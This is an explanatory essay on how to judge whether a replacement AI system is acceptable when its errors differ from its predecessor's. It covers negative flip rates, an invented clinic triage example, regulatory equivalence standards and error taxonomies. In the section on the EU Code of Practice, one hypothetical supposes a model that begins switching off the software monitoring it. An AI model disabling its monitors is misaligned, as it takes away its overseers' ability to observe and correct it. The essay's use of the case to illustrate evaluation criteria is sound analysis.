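# Judging whether a new AI system can replace its predecessor when their errors differ

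## What it means to replace a system whose errors differ

Organisations regularly replace the AI systems they rely on. A carmaker installs a new version of its driving software, a hospital buys a later release of the program that reads its scans, or a company moves its product to the next version of a language model. The new system has usually made fewer errors in testing than the old one, but it usually also gets some cases wrong that the old one got right, and it may fail in ways the old one never did. Whoever approves the change has to judge whether the improvements are worth the new errors.

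Here, the old system is the one now in use, and the new system is its proposed replacement. An error type is a class of errors grouped by what goes wrong and what harm follows.

### The decision and its options

A fictitious clinic uses software to sort the messages patients send through its online portal. The software marks each message urgent or routine and gives the nurse a one-line reason. The old system copies a phrase from the message as its reason, while the new system uses a language model to write one. Testers run both on the same 10,000 messages and count three types of error: an urgent message marked routine, a routine message marked urgent, and a correctly marked message whose reason mentions a symptom the patient never reported. All figures are invented, and for simplicity no system makes more than one error on a message.

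| Error type | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed urgent message | 60 | 40 |
| False alarm | 300 | 180 |
| Invented symptom | 0 | 20 |
| All errors | 360 | 240 |

The clinic can replace the old system outright, keep it, hand over only some of the messages, or run both systems side by side.

A clinic that keeps the old system accepts 360 errors in every 10,000 messages when it could have 240, even though keeping it looks cautious. Keeping it is also sometimes impossible. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that vendors of commercial language models retire old versions on published schedules, so a customer who does nothing loses access. The customer must then choose a successor. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe such a choice in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, for a question-answering product that ran on the model Claude 3 Haiku. They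 compared five candidates with that baseline on measures that included how often each replied that it did not know. The candidates also differed in price and in the regions where customers could get them.

Handing over only some cases works best when someone can tell in advance where the new system does worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) ranked requests by the estimated risk that the new model would lose an answer the old one had right, and sent the riskiest 10% back to the old model. Sending a request back also gives up any improvement the new model would have made on it. Of three trials they describe in detail, only one brought a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy. They chose the risk signal after seeing the results, so an organisation that had to choose one beforehand should expect a smaller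 gain.

There are several ways to run both systems. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a line of research that keeps the old model's predictions and, for each case, either chooses between the old and new predictions or merges them. The clinic could use a simpler rule and mark a message urgent whenever either system does. It would have to pay for two systems and might have to rebuild its software. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications that moved from one language model to another, reports that only 3% of the moves were in code that already had a switching layer for its requests. In 94% of the moves, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. The typical move changed about 20 lines in two files, but developers who added a switching layer during the move typically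 changed 164 lines in six files.

### Why a lower error rate does not settle it

An error rate gives every error the same weight. But in the clinic, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, while a missed urgent message can seriously harm a patient's health.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured a difference of this kind by having doctors check 450 notes that a language model wrote from consultation transcripts. The doctors labelled an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Major errors made up 44% of the 191 invented sentences and 16.7% of the 1,712 omissions. An invention was more than twice as likely to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for more major errors, 286 against 84. One revision of the model's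 instructions reduced omissions and slightly increased inventions. Most of the inventions were minor, so the trade was probably good, but the total number of errors would not have shown that. The doctors based their labels on the text, not on what happened to patients, and the team was testing its own product.

An update can help some users and harm others. Xu and Wu asked three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 test questions, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the score on a broad knowledge test rose by 2.3 percentage points, while the score on its medical questions fell by 3.2 points. There were only 57 medical questions, and the next model more than made up the loss, so this is weak evidence about the models' medical knowledge, but it shows how an average can rise while one group of users does worse. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the score on a test of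 following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 under scoring that tolerated small deviations in format. A firm whose software reads the replies automatically would be affected by nearly all of that drop, while a person reading them would hardly notice it. The clinic would want to know whether the 40 urgent messages that the new system misses come mostly from patients who write in a second language.

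Errors also differ in how easy they are to catch. A nurse can recognise a false alarm on opening the message, but a missed urgent message sits in the routine queue with nothing to draw attention to it. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, makes a similar point about omissions, which are hard to spot because the reviewer must recognise what is absent. An invented symptom is visible, but the prose gives no hint that it is false, so a nurse must compare the reason with the message to find out. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the output of language models as fluent, plausible and often indistinguishable from expert writing.

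*For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but review is less dependable when the draft reads well. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), reported in the trade magazine Medical Economics, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians did too little to correct it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The clinic therefore cannot assume that its nurses will filter out the 20 invented symptoms, or rely on the nurses' complaints to count them.

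### The same messages, case by case

Even if every error did the same harm, you still couldn't tell from the totals which messages each system got wrong. Testers can find out by scoring both systems on the same cases and sorting the cases into four groups: both right, both wrong, only the old system wrong, and only the new system wrong. In the clinic's test, both systems were wrong on 150 messages, only the old one on 210, and only the new one on 90.

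| | New system right | New system wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old system right | 9,550 | 90 | 9,640 |
| Old system wrong | 210 | 150 | 360 |
| Total | 9,760 | 240 | 10,000 |

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image classifiers, supplied the usual names. A *negative flip* is a case that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong; a positive flip is the reverse. The *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips as a share of all cases tested:

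negative flip rate = cases only the new system gets wrong ÷ all cases tested = 90 ÷ 10,000 = 0.9%

The change in the error rate is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. Here that is 0.9% − 2.1%, or −1.2 percentage points, so the error rate falls by a third, from 3.6% to 2.4%. The same fall could have come from 120 corrections and no new mistakes, or from 360 corrections and 240 new mistakes. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-point gain in accuracy in which 6% of cases are corrected and 5% become wrong.

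Real updates mix gains and losses. The total score rose in six of Xu and Wu's nine comparisons, but in those six the new model did worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions, by a margin too large and too consistent over 50 attempts to be chance. They had selected tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so the share may be lower in ordinary workloads. Yan and colleagues attribute such changes to training, which reduces a neural network's average error but doesn't determine which cases it still gets wrong.

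The *disagreement rate* is the share of cases on which the two systems give different outputs. Two systems with equal accuracy can still disagree often. Yan and colleagues found this with two networks that differed only in their random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4%. In the clinic, the outputs must differ on the 300 messages where exactly one system is right. On the 150 where both are wrong, the outputs are mostly the same, because two false alarms on one message count as the same output, as do two misses. They differ only where the new system has invented a symptom, which happens at most 20 times. If testers ignore harmless differences of wording, the disagreement rate is therefore between 3.0% and 3.2%. Testers can compute this rate before anyone has worked out the correct answers, and the negative flip rate can never exceed it.

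Published negative flip rates are not always comparable, because researchers use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all cases, as does *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024). Sheng and Lu use the same name for negative flips as a share of the cases the old model got right, which for the clinic gives 90 ÷ 9,640, or 0.93%. The two methods give similar rates here because the old system is nearly always right. If it were right only half the time, Sheng and Lu's rate would be double Yan and colleagues'. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, mention the opposite measure, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new one also gets right, which is 99.1% for the clinic.

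Cai and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the new system's error rate and call the result the negative flip impact. For the clinic this is 0.9% ÷ 2.4%, or 37.5%, so more than a third of the new system's errors are on messages that the old system handled correctly. The 0.9% and the 37.5% describe the same 90 messages, and a vendor could quote the smaller figure while a critic quotes the larger.

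A negative flip is different from a new type of error. Missing urgent messages is an old type of error that has become rarer, yet the old system may have caught all 40 of the urgent messages that the new system misses. In that case, the change would leave 40 patients worse off even as 60 others gained. An invented symptom is a type of error that the old system never produced, but it counts as a negative flip only if the old system handled that message correctly. To tell these possibilities apart, testers have to record the error type within each cell.

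The table also helps assess the option of running both systems. If the clinic marked a message urgent whenever either system did, it would miss an urgent message only when both systems missed it, so there could be no more than 40 misses. But the nurses would get every false alarm from either system. The two systems produce 480 false alarms between them and can share at most 150, so the nurses would get at least 330, more than the old system gave them on its own.

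### The order of the steps

The clinic should decide what the new system has to achieve before it looks at any results, since people who have seen the results can usually find a standard that the new system meets. It then needs one list of error types that covers both systems. An error form designed around the old system has no box for invented symptoms, so testers who used it would count 220 errors for the new system instead of 240. For the same reason, someone has to look for error types missing from the list. If more turn up during the comparison, the testers have to return to the list and add them.

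Once testers have the list, they compare the two systems on the same cases. They compare the result with any records of incidents from either system's real use. They also ask how nurses and other software have adapted to the old system's errors, because even a rare error can do harm where nobody is watching for it. The clinic needs all of this before it can weigh 20 fewer missed urgent messages and 120 fewer false alarms against 20 invented symptoms. If it judges the new system better overall, it introduces that system in stages and keeps the old one ready in case it needs to switch back.

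## Choosing the standard the new system must meet

Before testing starts, the clinic must choose what to compare the new system with and decide whether fewer errors of one type can make up for more errors of another. Regulators and companies have answered these questions differently, especially for errors that the old system never made, such as the invented symptoms. The old system's rate of zero for those errors doesn't show how many would be tolerable.

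### Globally at least equivalent

French law on guided transport, which includes trams and metros, requires a new or modified system to be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as the existing system or comparable ones. This principle is called *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME), or "globally at least equivalent". *Démonstration GAME*, a guide from STRMTG, the state service that helps supervise the safety of these systems, traces the obligation to a decree of 2003. The current rule is in Article 3 of *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017*. *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* sets a similar rule for local passenger railway lines.

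Because the rule applies to the overall level of safety, an operator can offset a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another, or with an operating measure such as extra maintenance. However, under STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), gains on individual accidents, such as a train hitting a pedestrian, cannot offset a shortfall on collective ones, such as derailments, collisions and fires. STRMTG justifies this by the severity of collective accidents and the public's aversion to them. An operator also cannot count the safety benefit of people switching from cars to the new tram, because that would lower the safety of future systems.

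An operator can prove equivalence by following recognised technical standards, by comparing the system with an existing one, or by analysing the risks directly. For a comparison, the existing system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. The operator must also identify and evaluate every difference between the two systems, and allow for any changes in technical standards since the older one was designed. STRMTG considers purely numerical proof unsuitable for a whole transport system, because too many factors interact.

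The same principle now applies to driverless road vehicles on fixed routes or in fixed zones. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), operators build their proof one hazard at a time. If they rely on a comparison with an existing system, they must show for each difference that their precautions prevent any loss of safety. If a new function has neither a technical standard nor an acceptable counterpart in an existing system, they must analyse its risks in detail. A new type of error therefore doesn't automatically rule out a system, but the operator must still address it when total errors fall. A clinic that borrowed this approach would have to examine the language model that writes the reasons, even though total errors fell by a third. The approach is weak where it depends on the operator noticing the difference that causes the new errors.

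### Substantial equivalence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a related test to medical devices through its 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device that the FDA has already cleared for the same intended use. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, about 98% of reviewed devices reach the market this way.

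Cohen Healthcare Law's *FDA medical device guidance* describes two ways for a new device to qualify. It can have the same intended use and technological characteristics as the predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the device is at least as safe and effective, and the difference must not raise new questions of safety and effectiveness. According to National Law Review's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on the Evaluation of 510(k) Substantial Equivalence*, the FDA refuses applications that take the intended use from one device and the technology from another.

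Because of the condition about new questions, a device could be safer on average and still fail the FDA's test. The clinic has to ask whether the new system's reasons are true to the message. It never had to ask this about the old system, which copied its reasons from the message. If the clinic borrowed the FDA's test, it could treat this as a different question of safety and reject the new system before comparing any totals. But the vendor could word the question more broadly, as how often the software misleads a nurse, and then the same question would apply to both systems. A House committee report, which the FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program* quotes, recommends reading "substantially equivalent" narrowly where safety and effectiveness require it, which favours treating the truth of the reasons as a different question.

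The test works poorly for machine learning because it starts from characteristics a reviewer can describe, such as design, materials and energy source. In a trained model, these can stay the same while the errors change, as with the two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. A reviewer comparing the classifiers' characteristics could reasonably call them the same and never reach the question about new risks. The FDA can ask for performance data, but this helps only if the data break down errors by type.

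This objection follows from how the test works and doesn't show that the FDA has cleared harmful software. But RAPS's *FDA Issues Guidance on Substantial Equivalence* cites metal-on-metal hip implants, where a failure to appreciate how new versions differed from earlier devices had disastrous effects on patients. Shapiro still defends substantial equivalence as the right approach for most devices.

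An update to a cleared device raises the same difficulty. The manufacturer must file a new notification if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the FDA acknowledges that manufacturers sometimes interpret that phrase differently than it does. A manufacturer that retrains a model may not know whether the change is significant until it has compared the new model's errors with the old one's. It can sometimes agree on a plan for changes with the FDA in advance.

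### Positive risk balance

Automated vehicles are usually compared with human drivers. Koopman and Wagner explain in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that a self-driving car has a positive risk balance if it is safer than a human driver. Developers usually express this as a lower rate of deaths than in comparable human-driven vehicles. Under this standard, a new type of error matters only for the harm it adds, so a car that causes a kind of crash human drivers never cause can still pass if it prevents enough other crashes.

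Koopman and Wagner object to relying on a general death rate because it doesn't show who bears the risk. A self-driving car could save its own passengers but kill more pedestrians. They would also count major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage. They would compare the car with people driving in the same conditions rather than with a national average. The choice of drivers matters too, since it is harder to match sober drivers than drivers overall.

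They also argue that developers can't prove a positive risk balance before release, because direct proof would probably take billions of miles of road testing. They imagine a developer who collects 100 million miles of road data for its simulations and drives 10 million test miles to check them. A dangerous situation that arises at random, on average once in 100 million miles, has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data and a 90% chance of never arising in the test drives. Twenty different situations this rare would together arise about once every 5 million miles. A fleet in service would meet them regularly, and the developer would have prepared for only some of them.

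Even a developer that could afford full road testing once probably couldn't afford to repeat it for every new version of the software. Koopman and Wagner therefore propose that a developer release a car when feasible testing and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety. The developer must then monitor the car closely, investigate near misses as well as crashes, and fix the problems it finds. They call this a positive trust balance. The proposal is realistic about what testing can show, but it exposes the public to risks that the developer has not yet measured, and it depends on the developer's willingness to act on early warnings. Koopman and Wagner recognise the danger and say that a developer may not justify low initial goals by promising later fixes.

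### Absence of unreasonable risk

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses a broader standard. The risk that remains after all precautions must be reasonable, and several kinds of evidence must support that conclusion. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them to software updates that affect safety and to new areas and vehicles.

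| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it measures against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. System safety | Causes of hazards, with the likelihood and worst plausible severity of each | Risk targets |
| 2. Cybersecurity | Weaknesses an attacker could exploit | The feasibility and impact of an attack |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement | Explicit tests for each requirement |
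| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start | A reference model of driving behaviour |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Human drivers and earlier releases |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Target rates |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules | Minimum scores and target rates |
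| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on context |
| 9. High severity | Situations with high potential for injury, and how often new ones turn up | Minimum coverage and driving proficiency |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, by worst plausible harm, cause and novelty | A resolution for every bug in scope |
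| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | A "very low" risk level, with deadlines for resolving anything above it |
| 12. Field safety | New or previously unaccepted risks in service | The extent and severity of possible harm |

Waymo's criteria use several baselines. The fifth requires a release to compare well with human drivers, and Waymo also checks whether predicted collisions have worsened since earlier releases. The sixth and seventh require a release to meet target rates, regardless of how the old software performed.

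None of the twelve criteria rules out a release simply because it fails in a new way, and some could miss a new error type. In the fourth, Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so a release can do worse than the reference driver in some scenarios if it does better in others. The ninth and tenth are more likely to expose a new error type, because reviewers look for dangerous situations missing from their list and consider how novel each bug is. The twelfth can also expose one, but only once the cars are on the road.

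Three groups take part in the approval. Each assessment method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the proposals and drafts a recommendation. A safety board approves the targets before each evaluation cycle begins, and later approves or rejects the release. When it approves a release, it can restrict where the cars drive, how many miles they cover and how quickly the new software spreads through the fleet.

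The final decision is a judgement. Waymo doesn't add the twelve results into a score, and no criterion formally outranks the others. A single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked entire releases. The board can therefore stop a release over one alarming new error even when the averages look good. It can also excuse such an error, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had, because Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, do not publish the targets. They also caution that the criteria are not sufficient by themselves, and Waymo's cars have since illegally passed stopped school buses.

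### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers AI models that could cause harm on a very large scale, which EU law calls systemic risk. It singles out four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the Code agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. This main test is absolute, so a new model can't pass it just by being no worse than the previous one.

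The Code also contains a relative test, which reduces the work for a model that resembles an earlier one. The company first needs a safe reference model. This must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, or have passed a full risk assessment on which the EU's AI Office has received a report. The company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for its own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its systemic risks unacceptable. The new model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

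1. After looking for risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could bring about that systemic risk.
2. On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or other characteristics that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

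The company must leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

A company has fewer duties for a model that qualifies. It need not have independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access to it afterwards. It also need not publish a summary of its safety report on the model. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can skip the report update it must otherwise give the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It must still explain in its report why the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or take on the full duties.

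A model with a new type of error is most likely to fail the first condition. Suppose a new model scores no higher than its predecessor on every benchmark, but has begun to switch off the software that monitors it. It would meet the second condition, because its benchmark scores have not risen. It would fail the first, because the company can now foresee a different way of losing control of it. It would probably fail the third too, since its tendencies have changed in a way that raises the risk. But a model can fail the first condition, unlike the third, without raising the risk. A materially different route to disaster disqualifies it even if other kinds of failure have become rarer and disaster is less likely overall.

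The protection has two gaps. The first and third conditions depend on what the company foresees or knows, so an error type that nobody has found can't disqualify a model. This is more concerning because one of the duties the Code lifts is outside evaluation, which might have found the error. The other gap is that the test covers only systemic risks. A model that starts inventing symptoms in patient messages could still count as similarly safe, so the clinic shouldn't treat that status as evidence about its own software.

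### Relative and absolute standards

With a relative standard, the clinic doesn't have to decide how much harm is acceptable in general. It only has to compare the two systems, which it can do on the same messages. But a relative standard works poorly when the new system makes a new type of error. If the clinic required the new system to be no worse on every error type, it would have to reject it for a single invented symptom in 10,000 messages, because the old system invented none. If the clinic compared only total errors, the new system could invent 140 symptoms and still match the old system's 360 errors.

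An absolute limit on invented symptoms would avoid both results, but the number is hard to choose because no earlier record shows what patients and nurses can tolerate. An absolute limit can also reduce safety. If the clinic allowed at most 30 missed urgent messages, it would reject the new system for missing 40 and keep the old one, which misses 60. Any absolute limit therefore needs a rule for what happens when the old system also fails it.

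The clinic can combine the two approaches by comparing the new system with the old on error types that both make, and setting a limit in advance for types the old system never made. It may also want a fixed limit on the most serious errors, because each update in a series could be slightly worse than its predecessor and still pass the comparison.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose that 500 of the clinic's 10,000 test messages are urgent, and that nurses sorting them all by hand would miss 30 urgent messages and raise 150 false alarms. If nobody sorted the messages, all 500 urgent ones would wait in the ordinary queue.

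| | Missed urgent message | False alarm | Invented symptom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New system | 40 | 180 | 20 |
| Old system | 60 | 300 | 0 |
| Nurses sorting by hand | 30 | 150 | 0 |
| No sorting | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The new system is better than the old one on two error types and worse on the third. It is worse than the nurses on all three. Compared with no sorting, it keeps 460 urgent messages out of the ordinary queue but produces 180 false alarms and 20 invented symptoms. A vendor trying to sell the system would choose the comparison with no sorting, while nurses who feared for their jobs would choose the comparison with nurses.

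The most useful baseline for a replacement decision is what the clinic would use if it rejected the new system, which is usually the old one. If the vendor is about to withdraw the old system, the alternative might be another product or a return to sorting by hand. The nurses' figures are a suitable baseline only if the clinic can pay for the hours, but they still show what careful work can achieve.

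Positive risk balance and GAME differ on whether a driverless system can be judged against human drivers. A developer can claim a positive risk balance because its driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Under GAME, an operator of a driverless shuttle in France may not count the safety gained when people leave ordinary road vehicles for the shuttle, and STRMTG requires any system used for comparison to be an automated road system too. Comparison with human drivers makes sense when a city is deciding whether to allow driverless vehicles at all, but it's a poor test for an update. If human drivers caused four injury crashes per million miles, the old software one and the new software two, the new software would have a positive risk balance but would double the injury crashes among people using the service.

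The old system may not be good enough to use as a baseline. If it causes harm, a new system that matches it will continue that harm. The French requirement for two years of favourable experience guards against this, as does the Code's requirement that a reference model have acceptable risks. The clinic could do the same by checking the old system's incident record before using it as the baseline.

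### Writing the standard down

The clinic should finish the following steps before anyone runs the new system on the test messages.

1. Find out whether a law, regulator or contract already imposes a standard. If so, treat it as the minimum.
2. Name the baseline, including the exact version of the old system. Choose what would really happen if the clinic rejected the new system, and check that its record is acceptable.
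3. Decide which error types may offset one another. The clinic might let fewer false alarms make up for more clumsy wording, but never for more missed urgent messages.
4. For each error type the old system makes, fix the largest increase that will still count as "no worse".
5. Set a limit for error types the old system never made, and include types that nobody has thought of yet. Say who will judge how serious they are.
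6. Decide what happens if the new system misses one requirement and meets the rest, and what happens if the old system would also fail.
7. Name the person who makes the final decision, then date the document and store it where the testers can't alter it. If someone later has a good reason to change the standard, record the reason and whether that person had seen any results.

The clinic's standard could set two limits. On the same 10,000 messages, the new system may not miss more urgent messages than the old one, and it may make no more than 50 errors of types the old system never made. A doctor must review each of those errors. If the new system meets both limits, the medical director weighs all of each system's errors by the harm they could do, and approves the new system only if its total is lower than the old system's. If it fails either limit, the old system stays in use while the vendor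 works on the problem.

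## Sorting both systems' errors into one list

The clinic's standard allows the new system at most 50 errors of types the old system never made. Whether the new system stays within that limit depends partly on how the testers sort its errors. An invented symptom makes a message sound more worrying than it is, so testers might file the error as a false alarm, and it would then not count towards the 50. The clinic's list of error types therefore needs definitions clear enough that two people would sort the same error the same way.

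### What to record about each error

The name of an error doesn't tell the clinic how much it matters. For each error, the testers should record six things, which for the clinic might look like this:

| | Missed urgent message | False alarm | Invented symptom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What went wrong | Urgent message marked routine | Routine message marked urgent | Reason mentions a symptom the patient never reported |
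| Severity if nobody corrects it | Delayed treatment, possibly death | A few minutes of a nurse's time | Wrong advice or treatment |
| Would the nurse notice? | Only on reaching it in the routine queue | Yes, on opening the message | Only by comparing the reason with the message |
| Can the harm be undone? | Often not | Yes | Usually, until someone acts on it |
| Who bears it? | The patient | Nurses, and patients waiting behind | The patient |
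| Does it repeat? | Wherever patients use the same wording | Wherever patients use the same wording | Wherever patients use the same wording |

The testers should rate each error's severity as if nobody will catch it, and record separately whether a nurse would notice it. Otherwise a tester who expects nurses to catch invented symptoms will rate them as mild, and the clinic will later discount them again for being easy to catch. Knowing the right answer also makes every error look obvious, so the testers should use only what is on the nurse's screen to judge whether a nurse would notice an error.

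Asgari and colleagues, whose doctors checked AI-written notes, rate harm on one scale that combines severity, expected recovery and the number of patients affected. A severe injury to one patient who should recover soon counts as "considerable" harm. The harm is "major" if recovery is not expected in the short term or if several patients are injured this severely, and "catastrophic" if both are true.

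Ten nurses sorting messages by hand will make different mistakes, but a program tends to make the same mistake wherever the same wording appears. If the vendor serves 200 clinics, a phrase that leads the system to invent a symptom could cause that error in all of them on the same day. Testers should note what seems to have triggered each error, because 20 invented symptoms with one cause are a different problem from 20 with separate causes.

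### Building the list

1. Draw the same number of errors from each system, so that the old system's more numerous errors don't dominate the list.
2. Remove anything that shows which system made each error.
3. Read the errors and draft a list of types, with a definition and an example for each.
4. Have two people sort the errors separately. Tell them what to do when one output contains several errors.
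5. Measure how often they agree.
6. Rewrite the definitions that caused disagreement, and try again on errors that neither person has seen.
7. Freeze the list, but keep a class called "other" for errors that fit nowhere else.

Hiding which system made each error is difficult for the clinic because the old system gives its reason by copying a phrase from the message, while the new one writes a sentence. A nurse who distrusts language models could recognise the new system's work and judge it more harshly. The testers can leave out the reason for missed messages and false alarms. They can't do this for invented symptoms, but they can rewrite both systems' reasons in one plain style. They can also ask the sorters to guess which system made each error. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the sorters can still tell the systems apart.

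Simple agreement can overstate how consistently two raters judge errors. Suppose a nurse and a doctor separately rate 200 errors, 100 from each system, as serious or not serious.

| | Doctor: serious | Doctor: not serious | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse: serious | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Nurse: not serious | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They agree on 170 errors, or 85%. But the nurse calls 20% of the errors serious and the doctor 25%, so if they rated at random in those proportions, they would both say "serious" 5% of the time and both say "not serious" 60% of the time. They would agree on 65% by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes this luck:

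kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers often look for at least 0.6, and sometimes 0.8, though these thresholds are conventions. The clinic's kappa is 0.57, so it should find out what caused the 30 disagreements. Someone who knows which system made each error should also calculate kappa separately for each system. If the sorters agree about the old system's errors but not the new system's, the definitions probably still fit only the old system.

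The list's definitions stay fixed while the comparison runs. The testers put any error that fits none of them into "other" with a written description, and a doctor reads every description. If several of these errors are alike, or if a single one could seriously harm a patient, the testers add a class. They must then sort both systems' errors again, because the old system may have made the same kind of error before the list had a class for it. The "other" class contains only errors that occur in the test, so the clinic must also deliberately search for unknown types.

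### Lists to start from

The clinic can borrow from existing lists of error types. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort about 7,000 wrong answers that 83 models gave on 35 test sets. They call the method ErrorMap and the resulting list ErrorAtlas. For each answer, the sorting model looked for the first major mistake, because later mistakes often follow from it, and gave that mistake a short label. It then grouped the labels into 17 categories and assigned each error to one.

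| Category | What the model did | Share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing required element | Left out something the task asked for | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstood the task | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | Drew a wrong inference | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | Mistook one thing for another | 9.0% |
| Computation error | Got a calculation wrong | 8.5% |
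| Output formatting error | Broke the required format | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | Added unneeded material | 7.1% |
| Factual error | Stated something false | 5.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | Left out a necessary explanation or step | 5.0% |
| Counting or enumeration error | Counted too many or too few cases | 4.7% |
| Answer selection error | Chose the wrong option | 4.4% |
| Naming or symbol error | Used a wrong name or symbol, for example in code | 3.2% |
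| Tool or API usage error | Misused another program, or failed to call it | 2.8% |
| Unit conversion error | Converted a measure wrongly | 1.8% |
| Inappropriate refusal | Refused without good reason | 1.4% |
| False positive detection | Reported an error that wasn't there | 1.0% |
| Error detection failure | Overlooked an error that was there | 0.7% |

The remaining 1% fell under "other" or were too hard to analyse.

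Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared what they call two versions of a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Pro's average score was 4.8% higher, and sorting the errors showed that Pro made far fewer computation errors and left its reasoning incomplete far less often. They suggest that a customer whose work involves little calculation could save money by choosing Flash. Flash is a cheaper alternative to Pro, not its predecessor, but the same method is useful for comparing an old system with a new one.

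The sorting is less certain than the percentages make it seem. A second language model accepted about 91% of the error analyses. But when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and checked 100 of the resulting labels by hand, a quarter were for a different error. When they rebuilt the list with a smaller model and half as many errors, the new list matched only about half of the original categories and had no category for factual errors or unjustified refusals. An organisation that automates the sorting should therefore have people check a sample from each system.

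ErrorAtlas doesn't record severity, so leaving out a polite closing and leaving out a drug allergy would both count as missing a required element. Translators have a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) that records both type and severity. It has seven main categories: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, local conventions such as date formats, suitability for the audience, and design. The evaluator also marks each error as neutral, minor, major or critical, commonly worth 0, 1, 5 and 25 points. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a variant that gives 0.1 points to a minor punctuation error, 1 to most other minor errors, 5 to most major errors, and 25 to a passage too garbled to count as a translation. On that scale, 50 misplaced commas count as much as one major mistranslation, so anyone using such points should keep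 the counts by type beside the total.

Asgari and colleagues' scheme is the closest to the clinic's problem. They divide the 191 invented sentences they found into four kinds. The model made up information in 82, denied something true in 56, mixed up unrelated topics in 33, and guessed at a cause in 20. They consider the denials the most worrying, because a reader who sees two contradictory statements may not be able to tell which is right. They sort omissions by what is missing. Details of the current problem accounted for 55% of major omissions, background such as past illnesses and medication for 35%, and information and plans for 10%. Two doctors reviewed each note and a senior clinician settled their disagreements, but Asgari and colleagues do not report in the main text how often the doctors disagreed.

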